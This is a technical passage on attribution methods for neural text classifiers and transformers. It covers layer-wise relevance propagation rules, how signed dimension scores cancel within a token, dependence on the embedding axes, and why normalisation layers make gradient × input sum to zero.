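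Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to other nonlinear functions. The basic rule amounts to gradient × input with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by its output divided by its input. These two quantities are equal for ReLU but can differ greatly for tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is 0.01, while its output divided by its input is 0.33, which is the average slope between 0 and 3. LRP is therefore less affected by saturation in a tanh network than the plain gradient is.

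Layer-wise relevance propagation has no such advantage in a ReLU network. The earlier example capped the evidence from "dreadful" with 2 − ReLU(2 − p), where p is the sum of the word's products. When p is 3, the ReLU outputs zero, so no relevance reaches "dreadful" and the word scores zero, as it did with gradient × input.

### Where conservation breaks

In the capped classifier, the logit of 1.5 consists of the constant 2 and −0.5 from "film". The constant is a bias, and it takes a relevance of 2 that no token receives. Bach and colleagues give the general formula. The inputs of a neuron together get

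R_k · (1 − b_k / z_k)

so the token scores no longer add up to the logit. Here they add up to −0.5. A bias with the opposite sign to z_k has the reverse effect, and the inputs get more relevance than the neuron had.

Some implementations restore the total by dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs. This credits tokens with relevance that comes from the model rather than the text, and even an input with a weight of zero gets a share. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that under certain LRP rules, an input can receive relevance even when the function doesn't depend on it.

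### Small denominators

If a neuron has two inputs that contribute 5 and −4.9, they nearly cancel and leave an activation of 0.1. If the neuron has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns 5 / 0.1 = 50 to the first input and −49 to the second. These shares add up to 1, as they should, but each is about fifty times as large in magnitude as the relevance being divided.

In a ReLU network, these numbers still match the network's linear approximation at this input. An activation of 0.1 can have a relevance of 1 only if the output's slope with respect to it is 10, and 50 is the contribution of 5 times that slope. But 50 greatly overstates the first input's effect, because the basic rule doesn't account for the neuron's cutoff at zero. Removing that input would turn the neuron off and lower the output by only 1. The second input's negative score is right, since removing that input would raise the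 neuron to 5 and, if the slope stayed at 10, increase the output by 49.

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) call division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods. Their version of the basic rule omits the bias from the denominator, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the same two inputs, whose contributions sum to 0.1, feed a neuron with a bias of 2, so its activation is 2.1. If the slope from the neuron to the output is 1, the first input should get a relevance of 5, but dividing by 0.1 instead of 2.1 gives it 105. They propose dividing by the number of inputs instead, which conserves relevance only up to a constant factor. They tested this on image models.

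Some nonlinearities cause trouble even when the bias is included. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. The ratio of output to input is therefore about 5 at an input of 0.1 and about 500 at 0.001. For ReLU and tanh, this ratio never exceeds 1. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores on sigmoid networks that classify handwritten digits, with relevance concentrated on a few pixels. They suspect this ratio is the cause.

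### Rules that limit the shares

Most of the alternatives to the basic rule keep the shares of a nearly cancelled neuron within bounds. The ε-rule adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_k a_i w_ik / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The γ-rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ, in both the numerator and the denominator, and leaves negative weights alone. With w⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise,

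R_i = Σ_k a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) / Σ_h a_h (w_hk + γ w_hk⁺) · R_k

where the sum over h includes the bias. The αβ-rule treats the two signs separately. Positive contributions divide α times the relevance among themselves, and negative contributions divide −β times the relevance, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

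R_i = Σ_k (a_i w_ik)⁺ / Σ_h (a_h w_hk)⁺ · R_k

For the neuron with inputs of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Share of the 5 | Share of the −4.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the ε-rule, this neuron loses half of its relevance. A neuron whose inputs add up to 10 would lose only 1%, so the loss falls mainly on neurons with conflicting or weak inputs. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues regard this as useful because it removes noise and leaves fewer inputs with a high score. But the scores no longer add up to the whole output. The rule also shrinks both inputs' shares by the same factor, so 25 and −24.5 cancel in the same proportion as before.

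The γ-rule keeps total relevance the same but changes how it is split between positive and negative contributions. If a neuron without a bias is active, its positive inputs together receive at most 1 + 1/γ times its relevance, which is 2 for γ = 1. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) derives such bounds layer by layer. As γ grows, negative shares shrink towards zero, which distorts the explanation in favour of positive evidence. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) reports that too high a γ quickly makes explanations very stable and insensitive.

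The αβ-rule discards the relative strength of the two sides. Inputs of 5 and −0.1 would also get 2 and −1, although here the negative input hardly mattered. The positive-only rule discards the opposition entirely, and this can change the sign of a token's score. Applying each rule in both layers of the small network gives:

| Rule | "dreadful" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
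| ε = 0.5 | 2.44 | −0.51 | 1.93 |
| γ = 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The positive-only rule assigns all 2.5 to neuron A and splits it in proportion to the neuron's positive inputs, so "dreadful" gets four fifths and "film" gets one fifth. "Film" therefore appears as evidence for the negative class, although setting its vector to zero would raise the negative logit from 2.5 to 3.

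Samek and colleagues nevertheless suggest the positive-only rule as a first choice for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because it has no setting to tune. For image classifiers they recommend the basic rule only in the very top layers, the ε-rule in the upper layers, and the γ- or αβ-rule further down. Sarpong and Commey, however, assign the γ-rule to the upper layers.

In the first layer of a text model, the γ- and αβ-rules run into a problem because they assume inputs are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but not for embeddings. The second dimension of "dreadful" is −1 and its weight to neuron A is −1, so it contributes +1. The γ-rule doesn't strengthen this positive contribution because it boosts only positive weights. One rule designed for such first layers divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights but ignores the embedding's values. The ε-rule makes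 no assumption about signs, and Samek and colleagues note that it worked well on a text classifier with word embeddings.

### The first text classifier

That classifier was the same type as the newsgroup model that Arras and colleagues used in 2016. Their network represents each word by a fixed vector of 300 numbers. Each of its 800 filters scores every pair of neighbouring words. After a ReLU, max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score in the document. A final linear layer turns these 800 numbers into scores for the twenty topics. The network classified 80.19% of the test documents correctly.

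Going backward, LRP divides the score of one topic among the 800 filters. Each filter passes all its relevance to the word pair that produced its highest score. The other pairs get nothing from that filter, even if one of them came a close second and would have replaced the winner had it been missing. Within the winning pair, the filter's relevance goes to 600 embedding dimensions by the ε-rule, with ε at 0.01 and the biases divided equally among the inputs. The researchers then added up the 300 signed numbers for each word. (They used the separate numbers only for an experiment with document vectors.)

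For comparison, they also scored words by sensitivity, the sum of the squared slopes across a word's dimensions. This is the square of the L2 norm used for saliency, so it ranks words in the same order. In their example document, "ride" has a strongly negative LRP score for topics other than motorcycles, but its sensitivity score is mildly positive.

LRP did better than sensitivity in both of the deletion tests described earlier. On correctly classified documents, accuracy fell fastest with LRP, slower with sensitivity, and slowest with random deletion. The random results were averaged over ten runs, and all the results were published as curves, without figures for the drops. On misclassified documents, where deletion began with the lowest scores, sensitivity did worse than random deletion.

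The second result was almost inevitable. Sensitivity scores are unsigned, so the lowest ones belong to words that hardly affect the output, not to words that count against the true topic. Removing the lowest-scoring words should change little, so an unsigned score can't do well on this test even if it measures sensitivity accurately.

The first result is better evidence, but we can learn little from it about LRP in particular. The network's only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling, and the winner-take-all rule for max-pooling matches its gradient, so LRP here is gradient × input, apart from ε and the shared biases. The test therefore compares a signed sum of gradient × embedding products with the squared gradient alone. It also deletes a word by setting its vector to zero, and gradient × input estimates the effect of exactly that change. The signed sum was a better guide to zeroing words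 than the size of the gradient. The experiment didn't include the sum of the absolute LRP scores, so it can't show whether keeping the signs within each word helped.

### Gates and recurrent models

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) moved on to a network where LRP and gradient × input differ. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that reads each sentence in both directions. Li and colleagues had trained it to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It was right 46.3% of the time with five classes, and 82.9% of the time when it only had to tell positive from negative.

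An LSTM controls its memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number, the source, and so determines how much of it gets through. The basic rule divides a sum among its terms and doesn't cover products. Gradient × input applies to products but counts them twice. The slope with respect to the source is the gate, and the slope with respect to the gate is the source, so the gate and the source each receive the full product, gate × source.

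One rule for the product of a gate and a source gives all the relevance to the source and none to the gate. The rationale is that the gate has already had its effect: if it is nearly closed, the product is small, and the layer above will have assigned it little relevance. The rule conserves relevance, but a word that affects the output only by closing a gate receives none.

Other researchers have tried splitting the relevance equally, or in proportion to the two values. The proportional split can again mean dividing by a small number. For example, a gate at 0.95 and a source at −0.9 add up to 0.05, so they receive 19 and −18 times the relevance. Samek and colleagues report that giving all the relevance to the source worked clearly better than either split on standard LSTMs, though not always on customised ones. Methods such as *AttnLRP* (2024) add rules for the further products in transformers.

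The 2017 deletion test used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each, again by setting their vectors to zero. They again compared the signed sum of LRP relevances, now over 60 dimensions, with sensitivity, the sum of squared slopes. LRP had the larger effect in both directions, and sensitivity again did worse than random deletion on misclassified sentences. They also compared a version of LRP that assigned some relevance to the biases with one that redistributed that relevance among the inputs to conserve the total exactly. The exact version did slightly worse, so enforcing conservation did not improve faithfulness in this test.

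The highest- and lowest-scoring words across the whole test set show how LRP and sensitivity differ. For the class "very positive", LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and its bottom ten included "forgettable", "shame" and "nonsense". Sensitivity's top ten included strongly negative words such as "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". "Wall" was in the top ten for both. LRP scores also changed with context. For the class "very negative", "n't" had a negative score before "waste" and a positive one before "worth".

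Neither paper's deletion test included gradient × input, so the tests don't show how much the gate rule itself contributed. Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradient × input on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects and reads the questions with an LSTM. They took the three highest-scoring words from each question. When a question asked whether objects had the same shape, LRP picked "shape" most often, in 5,534 questions, while gradient × input most often picked "object", "the" and "thing". On questions about colour, both methods picked "color" most often. This is weaker evidence than a deletion test, because it credits a method for picking words that people expect to matter. In the individual questions they examined, the researchers found neither method clearly better at scoring words, though gradient × input seemed to favour the last words of a question.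 They suspect this happens because gradients fade as they pass back through the LSTM's memory.

In another analysis, Arras and colleagues measured how relevance was distributed along the length of a sentence. They removed the signs from the word scores before adding up those of neighbouring words, so that negative scores wouldn't cancel positive ones. But each word's score was already a sum of 60 positive and negative numbers, which could also cancel.

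## Why do the signed scores inside one token cancel?

Gradient × input and LRP both finish by adding up the positive and negative numbers within each token, and the two signs offset each other. To measure how much disappears in the addition, write e_j for dimension j of a token's embedding, g_j for the gradient in that dimension, and d for the number of dimensions. The dimension scores and their two sums are

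c_j = e_j g_j

signed sum: S = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d

absolute sum: A = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_d|

The ratio |S| / A is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. (The calculations below are our own, except where a paper's name goes with them.)

In the linear "dreadful film" classifier, the ratio is 1 for "dreadful", whose three scores are all positive, and 0.11 for "film", whose scores of 2, −1.5 and −1 mostly cancel.

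Many studies average the dimension scores instead of adding them. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) defines this average as the signed sum divided by the number of dimensions, d. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, suspected that an average over so many values "smooths out any differences in the values". Dividing by d shrinks every token's score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking, so if averaging does blur the differences between tokens, the cause must be positive and negative scores cancelling in the sum.

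### Does a zero hide anything?

Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient at its position is (1, 2). Multiplying them dimension by dimension gives scores of +2 and −2, so the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 4. These scores do not necessarily mean that the token provides equally strong evidence for and against the output.

The simplest model with this gradient is f = e₁ + 2e₂. Its output is 2 − 2 = 0 for this token and also 0 for the zero vector, so zeroing the token changes nothing. The signed sum estimates this change, so its score of 0 is exactly right. The absolute sum of 4 adds the sizes of two separate changes. Zeroing only the first dimension would lower f by 2, and zeroing only the second would raise it by 2. No edit to the text can make either change, because a word enters the model as a whole vector.

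Now replace the token with another one, whose embedding is b = (1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, so the choice of word does matter here. With b as the baseline, the score is

(e − b) · g = e · g − b · g = 0 − 1 = −1

and the dimension scores are +1 and −2. Both answers are correct. The model's output is the same for this token as for the zero vector, and lower by 1 than for b. In two dimensions, the baselines that give the token a score of 0 all lie on one straight line. With 768 dimensions they fill a flat surface of 767 dimensions, but another word's embedding would land exactly on it only by coincidence.

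A score of 0 against the zero vector is thus informative only if that vector is a sensible stand-in for "no word", which it may not be. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a zero embedding to represent an absent token and warns that it "is not a neutral baseline" in that setting. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead measures each prompt token against the embedding of the end-of-sequence marker. It computes the log probability of a fixed response with the original prompt and again with the marker's embedding in place of selected tokens, then divides the difference among those tokens as signed contributions that add up to it. If a token's dimension scores cancel here, the token has the same estimated effect as an end marker, but its effect could still differ a good deal from that of a zero vector or a synonym.

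Saliency, which measures sensitivity instead, doesn't vanish in the example: the gradient has length √5, or 2.24.

### How much cancellation does chance produce?

The signed sum is a dot product, so it also equals

S = |e| |g| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. A small signed sum can come from a short embedding or from a short gradient, which means an output that hardly responds at this position. It can also come from an angle close to 90°, and then there are large positive and negative scores to cancel. In the example, the angle is exactly 90°. (The normalisation layers of a transformer can force such an angle by construction, whatever the word.)

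Near-perpendicular vectors are rare on a sheet of paper and normal in high dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions lie within about 2° of a right angle two thirds of the time. For the ratio of the two sums, suppose that the dimension scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The size of one score averages 0.80σ, so the absolute sum is about 0.80σ · d. The signed sum also follows a Gaussian distribution, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of terms. Its size averages 0.80σ · √d. Dividing gives

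|S| / A ≈ 1 / √d

| Dimensions | Average ratio | One token in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.9% | 32% |
| 300 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 768 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 3.8% |

In a model with 768 dimensions, a token whose scores are unrelated to each other loses about 96% of its absolute sum to cancellation, and one such token in six loses more than 99%. Because chance alone produces cancellation this heavy, it doesn't show that the word contains conflicting evidence.

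Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, makes the same point about angles inside transformers. Oskin trained small language models with 768 dimensions and warns that angles near 90° are easy to over-read unless one compares them with a suitable random case. For a token's dimension scores, such a comparison is simple. Keep their sizes and give each a random sign. The sums that result scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

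√(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_d²)

If the actual signed sum is several times this number in size, the signs agree more than they would by chance. For "film", the number is 2.69 and the signed sum is 0.5 in size, so the signs look no different from random ones, although three dimensions provide little evidence.

Some methods use this quantity as a token's score. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a measure of a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by the square root of the sum of their squared dimension scores. It keeps the signed sums to check that their total over all tokens matches a difference in the output. The ranking ignores the actual signs and reflects how large a token's signed sum would typically be if its signs were random.

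The 1/√d estimate is rough. If the embedding and the gradient are each Gaussian and independent, their products have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the average ratio for 768 dimensions is 4.5% instead of 3.6%. Dependence between the dimensions can change the ratio more. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of scores would raise it to about 11%, because the small correlations add up across nearly 300,000 pairs.

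Some evidence suggests that the dimensions are close to independent. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, measured how much the sign of one dimension reveals about the sign of another in the hidden states (the vectors passed from layer to layer) of four language models. The average was below 0.006 bits, where 1 bit would mean that one sign determines the other. But 0.006 bits still allows a correlation of about 0.09, which would make the estimate badly wrong if all the correlations were in the same direction. Nalagatla also measured hidden states, not products of embeddings and gradients. For a particular model, it is safer to compute the ratio over many tokens than to assume it.

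The signed sum can be informative even when the ratio is low. Suppose the 768 scores have a mean of a tenth of their standard deviation, σ. Then 54% of them are positive and 46% negative. The signed sum would be about 77σ, against a chance spread of 28σ, so it would be clearly positive even though the ratio would be only about 12%.

### What happens if the axes turn?

Describing a token's signed scores as conflicting evidence assumes that the embedding's dimensions are meaningful units. In the two-dimensional example, we can rotate the coordinate axes, without moving either vector, so that one axis lies along the embedding. The embedding (2, −1) becomes (√5, 0), and the gradient (1, 2), which is perpendicular to it, becomes (0, √5). Both dimension scores are now 0, so the signed sum is still 0, but the absolute sum has fallen from 4 to 0. Rotating the axes another 45° raises the absolute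 sum to 5.

In any number of dimensions, the absolute sum can be anywhere from |S| to |e| |g|, depending on the choice of axes. It equals |S| when one axis lies along the embedding, because only one product is then nonzero. It equals |e| |g| when the absolute values of the embedding's components are proportional to those of the gradient's. The ratio of |S| to the absolute sum therefore also depends partly on the axes, and can take any value from |cos θ| to 1.

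Renumbering the vocabulary showed earlier that a slope along the token index measures nothing in the model. Rotating the axes is the same kind of test, and it works on real transformers. The test multiplies every row of the embedding table by a rotation matrix Q. Each later matrix that reads from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, is changed to undo the rotation first, and each matrix that writes to the stream is changed to apply it. The model's outputs stay the same. *QuaRot* (2024) calls this property computational invariance and uses it to prepare models for storage in 4-bit numbers. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share a single rotation.

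Normalisation layers are the only obstacle. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which a rotation preserves, and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, its gain. The gains depend on the axes, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next weight matrix can absorb them. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the dimensions, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring layers, which leaves an RMSNorm.

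*QuaRot*'s construction assumes that the model normalises before each block of layers. BERT and DistilBERT normalise afterwards, so the rotation doesn't fold into their weights as neatly. This hardly matters for token scores, because a program can store any model's embedding table in rotated form and multiply by the inverse rotation before the first layer without changing the outputs.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained language model with 200 million parameters, modified to use a form of RMSNorm. The model's error on test text rose very slightly from about 3.02. Training the same model from a different random start changed the error much more.

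The axioms that Sarpong and Commey collect include implementation invariance, which requires that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions. A token's signed sum satisfies this requirement when the embedding is rotated, because the gradient rotates with it and (eQ) · (gQ) = e · g. The absolute sum does not, and neither does the root of summed squares in *XU-RS*, which drops from 2.83 to 0 in the example.

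Some saliency scores also depend on the choice of axes. The L2 norm of the gradient is 2.24 in either set of axes, while the L1 norm falls from 3 to 2.24. Singh (2026) uses this difference in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* to sort training algorithms by whether they depend on the choice of axes. Averaging the gradient's signed components, one of the options that Bastings and colleagues test, depends on the axes as well. It measures the slope of the output in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which can become any direction when the axes are rotated.

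LRP rules also differ in whether rotating the embedding axes can change a token's total relevance. Under the basic rule and the ε-rule, the total stays the same because the share that a neuron passes to a token depends on the dot product of the token's embedding and the neuron's weights, which rotation preserves. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently can change the total when they are used in the first layer. Suppose the token (2, −1) and a second token, (0.2, 0.4), feed a neuron with weights (1, 2) for each. The first token contributes +2 and −2, and the second contributes 0.2 and 0.8. The positive-only rule gives the first token two thirds of the neuron's relevance. In the rotated axes, the first token contributes 0 and 0, and the second contributes 0 and 1, so the same rule gives the first token no relevance.

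### Are real embedding axes special anyway?

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training favours some of a network's axes, even though what the network can compute doesn't depend on them. They expected that it doesn't favour any. A property that the model represents would then lie in an arbitrary direction, with about 1/√d of its size on each of the d axes, and the numbers in a vector would look like Gaussian samples. They measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and is 3 for a Gaussian. The kurtosis of their model's vectors was far higher than 3 in the original axes, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions were outliers, containing values larger than 6 in magnitude.

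Replacing LayerNorm with the form of RMSNorm that has no preferred axes did not remove the outliers. The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers disappeared from the residual stream. But when all the layers shared one rotation, extreme values reappeared in the axes the layers computed in. This made the training algorithm, Adam, the most likely cause, because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes as special.

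Later work supports the suspicion. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that a language model with 12 million parameters developed outlier dimensions when trained with Adam, but no special axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *S2D* (2026) reviews further studies, including one in which rotating the axes for training removed the outliers without harming performance. Singh compared pairs of models that differed only by a rotation within their attention weights. The models in each pair stayed alike under plain gradient descent but diverged from the first step under Adam. So real axes are special, but mostly as a side effect of how developers train models.

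Outliers would still distort the sums. If 40 of 1,280 dimensions had scores 20 times as large as the rest, they would supply 39% of the absolute sum, and the ratio expected by chance would rise from 2.8% to 6.4%. An absolute sum would then partly measure how much a token involves the outlier dimensions. It is less clear how strongly this affects the scores of input tokens, because Elhage and colleagues measured the residual stream, not the embedding table, and the outliers grew in number through the layers.

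Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models push the prediction towards common words. When a common word would be wrong, the remaining dimensions can counterbalance this push. Positive and negative scores in that layer could therefore reflect a real opposition between groups of dimensions. No comparable finding exists for the input embeddings.

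Nalagatla argues that ordinary dimensions are meaningful as well, and that a model's hidden states can be read from their signs. For each of 175 word categories, such as animals and professions, Nalagatla looked for the single dimension whose sign best separated the category's words from the rest of the vocabulary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these dimensions averaged between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the model. A vote among many dimensions reached at least 0.97. Reversing the signs of a category's whole group of dimensions while the model was running made that category's words less likely.

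These results give little support to reading one embedding dimension at a time. Reversing signs had no effect until it covered about 200 to 500 dimensions. The groups of dimensions differed in every layer, so findings from a late layer don't carry over to the embedding table. The experiment used random sets of words for comparison, not randomly rotated axes. A category that lies along one direction will show up on many axes under any choice of axes, so the experiment can't show that the model's own axes are better than others. Nalagatla doesn't claim that they are the only or the best choice.

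Even a meaningful axis would lose its meaning if someone retrained the model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, an open language model, and found that the internal axes of any two runs differed by what looked like a random rotation. After fitting that one rotation, McCann could use tools built for one run on another. Oskin similarly found that two models of about 125 million parameters represented their concepts in unrelated sets of directions. Both studies used small models.

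### Opposition that doesn't depend on the axes

A token can still contain evidence that pulls in two directions. The place to look for it is the network's neurons. Replace the linear model with two ReLU neurons:

A₁ = ReLU(e₁)

A₂ = ReLU(−2e₂)

f = A₁ − A₂

For the token (2, −1), both neurons have the value 2, so the output is 0. The gradient is (1, 2) and the dimension scores are +2 and −2, as in the linear model. But this network computes two separate quantities from the token, and one offsets the other. Rotating the embedding axes, with the weights adjusted to match, leaves both neurons at 2. The neurons can't likewise be rotated, because ReLU acts on each separately, and mixing them before ReLU would change the function.

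The linear model has no such pair of quantities, yet the embedding and the gradient are the same in both cases. Any formula that uses only these two vectors therefore gives the same result whether the zero comes from a real conflict in the network or from an embedding that happens to be perpendicular to the gradient.

Whether the token makes a "real contribution" depends on which change is considered. Setting its vector to zero leaves the output at 0, as the signed sum predicts. Replacing the vector with (1, 0) raises the output to 1. If another token switched off the second neuron, the output would rise to 2, and all of it would come from this token. The signed sum estimates the net effect of having this vector instead of a zero vector while the rest of the text stays the same. It doesn't measure the effect of choosing a different token, or anything the network computes from this token and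 then cancels out.

The absolute sum isn't a reliable measure of the neurons' activity. Here it equals the two neurons' total activity, 4, only because each neuron takes input from a single embedding dimension. In the rotated axes the absolute sum is 0, although the neurons are just as active.

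## Why does gradient × input fail in transformers?

Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking a token's embedding to zero length. In a transformer, however, the normalisation layers discard a vector's length, so the gradient can be perpendicular to the embedding for every token of every text. The signed sum of their elementwise product is then zero.

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from its own and other positions, with weights the model recomputes for each text. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, and a normalisation layer before or after each part keeps the vectors at a standard size.

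### Two sums that are always zero

Because RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, doubling the vector doesn't change the result. If the output f depends on e only through this normalised form, then for every positive number c

f(c e) = f(e)

Now take the slope of both sides with respect to c. On the right it is zero, because c doesn't occur there. On the left, at c = 1, the chain rule gives the sum of each dimension times its gradient. Therefore

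e · g = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_d g_d = 0

This holds whatever the later layers compute. For example, if f = e₁ / |e| and e = (3, 4), the output is 3 / 5 = 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the two scores are +0.384 and −0.384.

The first dimension appears in both the numerator and the norm of this formula. The numerator alone would give scores of 0.6 and 0. But raising either dimension also lengthens the vector, which lowers f, and this adds −0.216 to the first score and −0.384 to the second. These add up to −0.6, which cancels the numerator's contribution. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the general result that if gradient × input accounts fully for each of two functions, it gives a total of zero for their quotient.

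Taken separately, the two scores are reasonable. Setting the first dimension to zero would lower f by 0.6, and setting the second to zero would raise it by 0.4, so both scores have the right sign and the second is close in size. Their sum estimates the effect of shrinking the whole vector, and f stays the same when the vector shrinks to a half or a hundredth of its length. At the zero vector, f is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

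Real layers avoid that division by adding a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, and a little of the score then survives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculate how much for LayerNorm in their Proposition 3.2. With R for the gradient × input score of a dimension, x for the vector that enters the layer and y for the one that leaves it,

sum of R(x) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · sum of R(y)

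If the variance is 0.01 and ε is 0.00001, only about a thousandth of the relevance passes through LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues saw this collapse when they compared relevance before and after a LayerNorm layer. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) derives the same factor from the layer's matrix of derivatives. The layer scales changes along the centred vector by ε / (ε + Var[x]) relative to changes in nearly every other direction.

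Ali and colleagues describe N, the number of values that go into the mean, as the number of tokens in the sequence. Standard LayerNorm takes the mean over the dimensions of a single token's vector, as *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines it. The algebra is the same either way, but under Ali and colleagues' description the scores for one dimension would cancel across the tokens of a sentence, while in a standard model the scores cancel across the dimensions of each token's vector.

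LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the dimensions, and this produces another zero. Adding the same number t to every dimension doesn't change the output:

f(e + t · (1, 1, …, 1)) = f(e)

Taking the slope with respect to t gives

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_d = 0

With LayerNorm, the components of the raw gradient add up to zero, rather than their products with the embedding, and this holds for any ε. (In the RMSNorm example, the components add up to 0.032.) Xu and colleagues prove the zero sum while studying why LayerNorm helps training. It rules out averaging the signed components of the gradient, one of the options that Bastings and colleagues tested. If the model applies LayerNorm to a token's vector before doing anything else with it, that average is zero for every token.

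### Word, position and segment in BERT

BERT is such a model. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes its first steps. For each token, BERT adds the word's embedding w, a vector p for the position in the text, and a vector s for the segment, which tells the first of two sentences from the second. It then applies LayerNorm to the sum. Everything the model does with the token happens after that, so

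(w + p + s) · g = 0

A program that multiplies the gradient by the whole sum therefore gets zero for every token, apart from rounding errors and the effect of ε. If it then rescales the scores so that the largest gets the darkest shade, the heatmap will look normal even though it shows only these residuals.

Programs that supply their own vectors to BERT usually replace only the word part, and the model still adds the other two. The score they compute is

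w · g = −(p + s) · g

So the word's score is always the combined score of its position and segment with the sign reversed. Its size can't exceed the length of p + s times the length of the gradient, no matter how long the word's embedding is or how much the word matters.

The vector (3, 4) from the example can be split into a word part (3, 3) and a position part (0, 1). The word part gets a score of 0.384 − 0.288 = 0.096, and the position part gets −0.096. The word part's score correctly describes the effect of a small step: if the word part grew slightly while the position part stayed the same, their sum would turn towards the first axis and f would rise a little. But the score is a poor guide to the effect of removing the word part, which would lower f from 0.6 to 0.

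BERT adds the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer to the residual stream, then normalises again. The same identity applies there, so at each position the vector already in the stream and the output added to it receive scores of equal size and opposite sign.

Integrated gradients has the same problem if its path shrinks the entire normalised vector towards zero. At a fraction α of the way to (3, 4), the gradient is (0.128, −0.096) divided by α, which is still perpendicular to (3, 4), so every point on the path contributes zero to the sum, however many points are used. With ε in the formula, f climbs from 0 to 0.6, but in a tiny stretch next to the zero vector that evenly spaced points miss. If the path scales only the word part and leaves the position vector in place, the sum is no longer exactly zero. Mehri and colleagues tested both methods on a vision transformer by removing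 the highest-scoring parts of an image first. Integrated gradients averaged 36.6 over four datasets and gradient × input 37.0, where higher is better. A random order got 26.9.

### Models that normalise before each layer

GPT-2, Llama and most other decoders, the models that generate text one token at a time, put the normalisation elsewhere. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write the two steps of a layer as

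x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

The stream itself stays unnormalised, and each part receives a normalised copy. A token's embedding therefore reaches the output by two routes. It goes into the stream unchanged, and it also goes into the first attention layer as a normalised copy. The gradient is the sum of the gradients along the two routes, and the one that passes through the normalised copy is perpendicular to the embedding:

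e · g = e · g_stream + e · g_attention = e · g_stream + 0

So whatever the first attention layer does with a token, including passing its content on to other positions, adds nothing to the token's summed score. (GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding first, so there the zero belongs to the sum of the two. Llama handles position inside the attention layers.)

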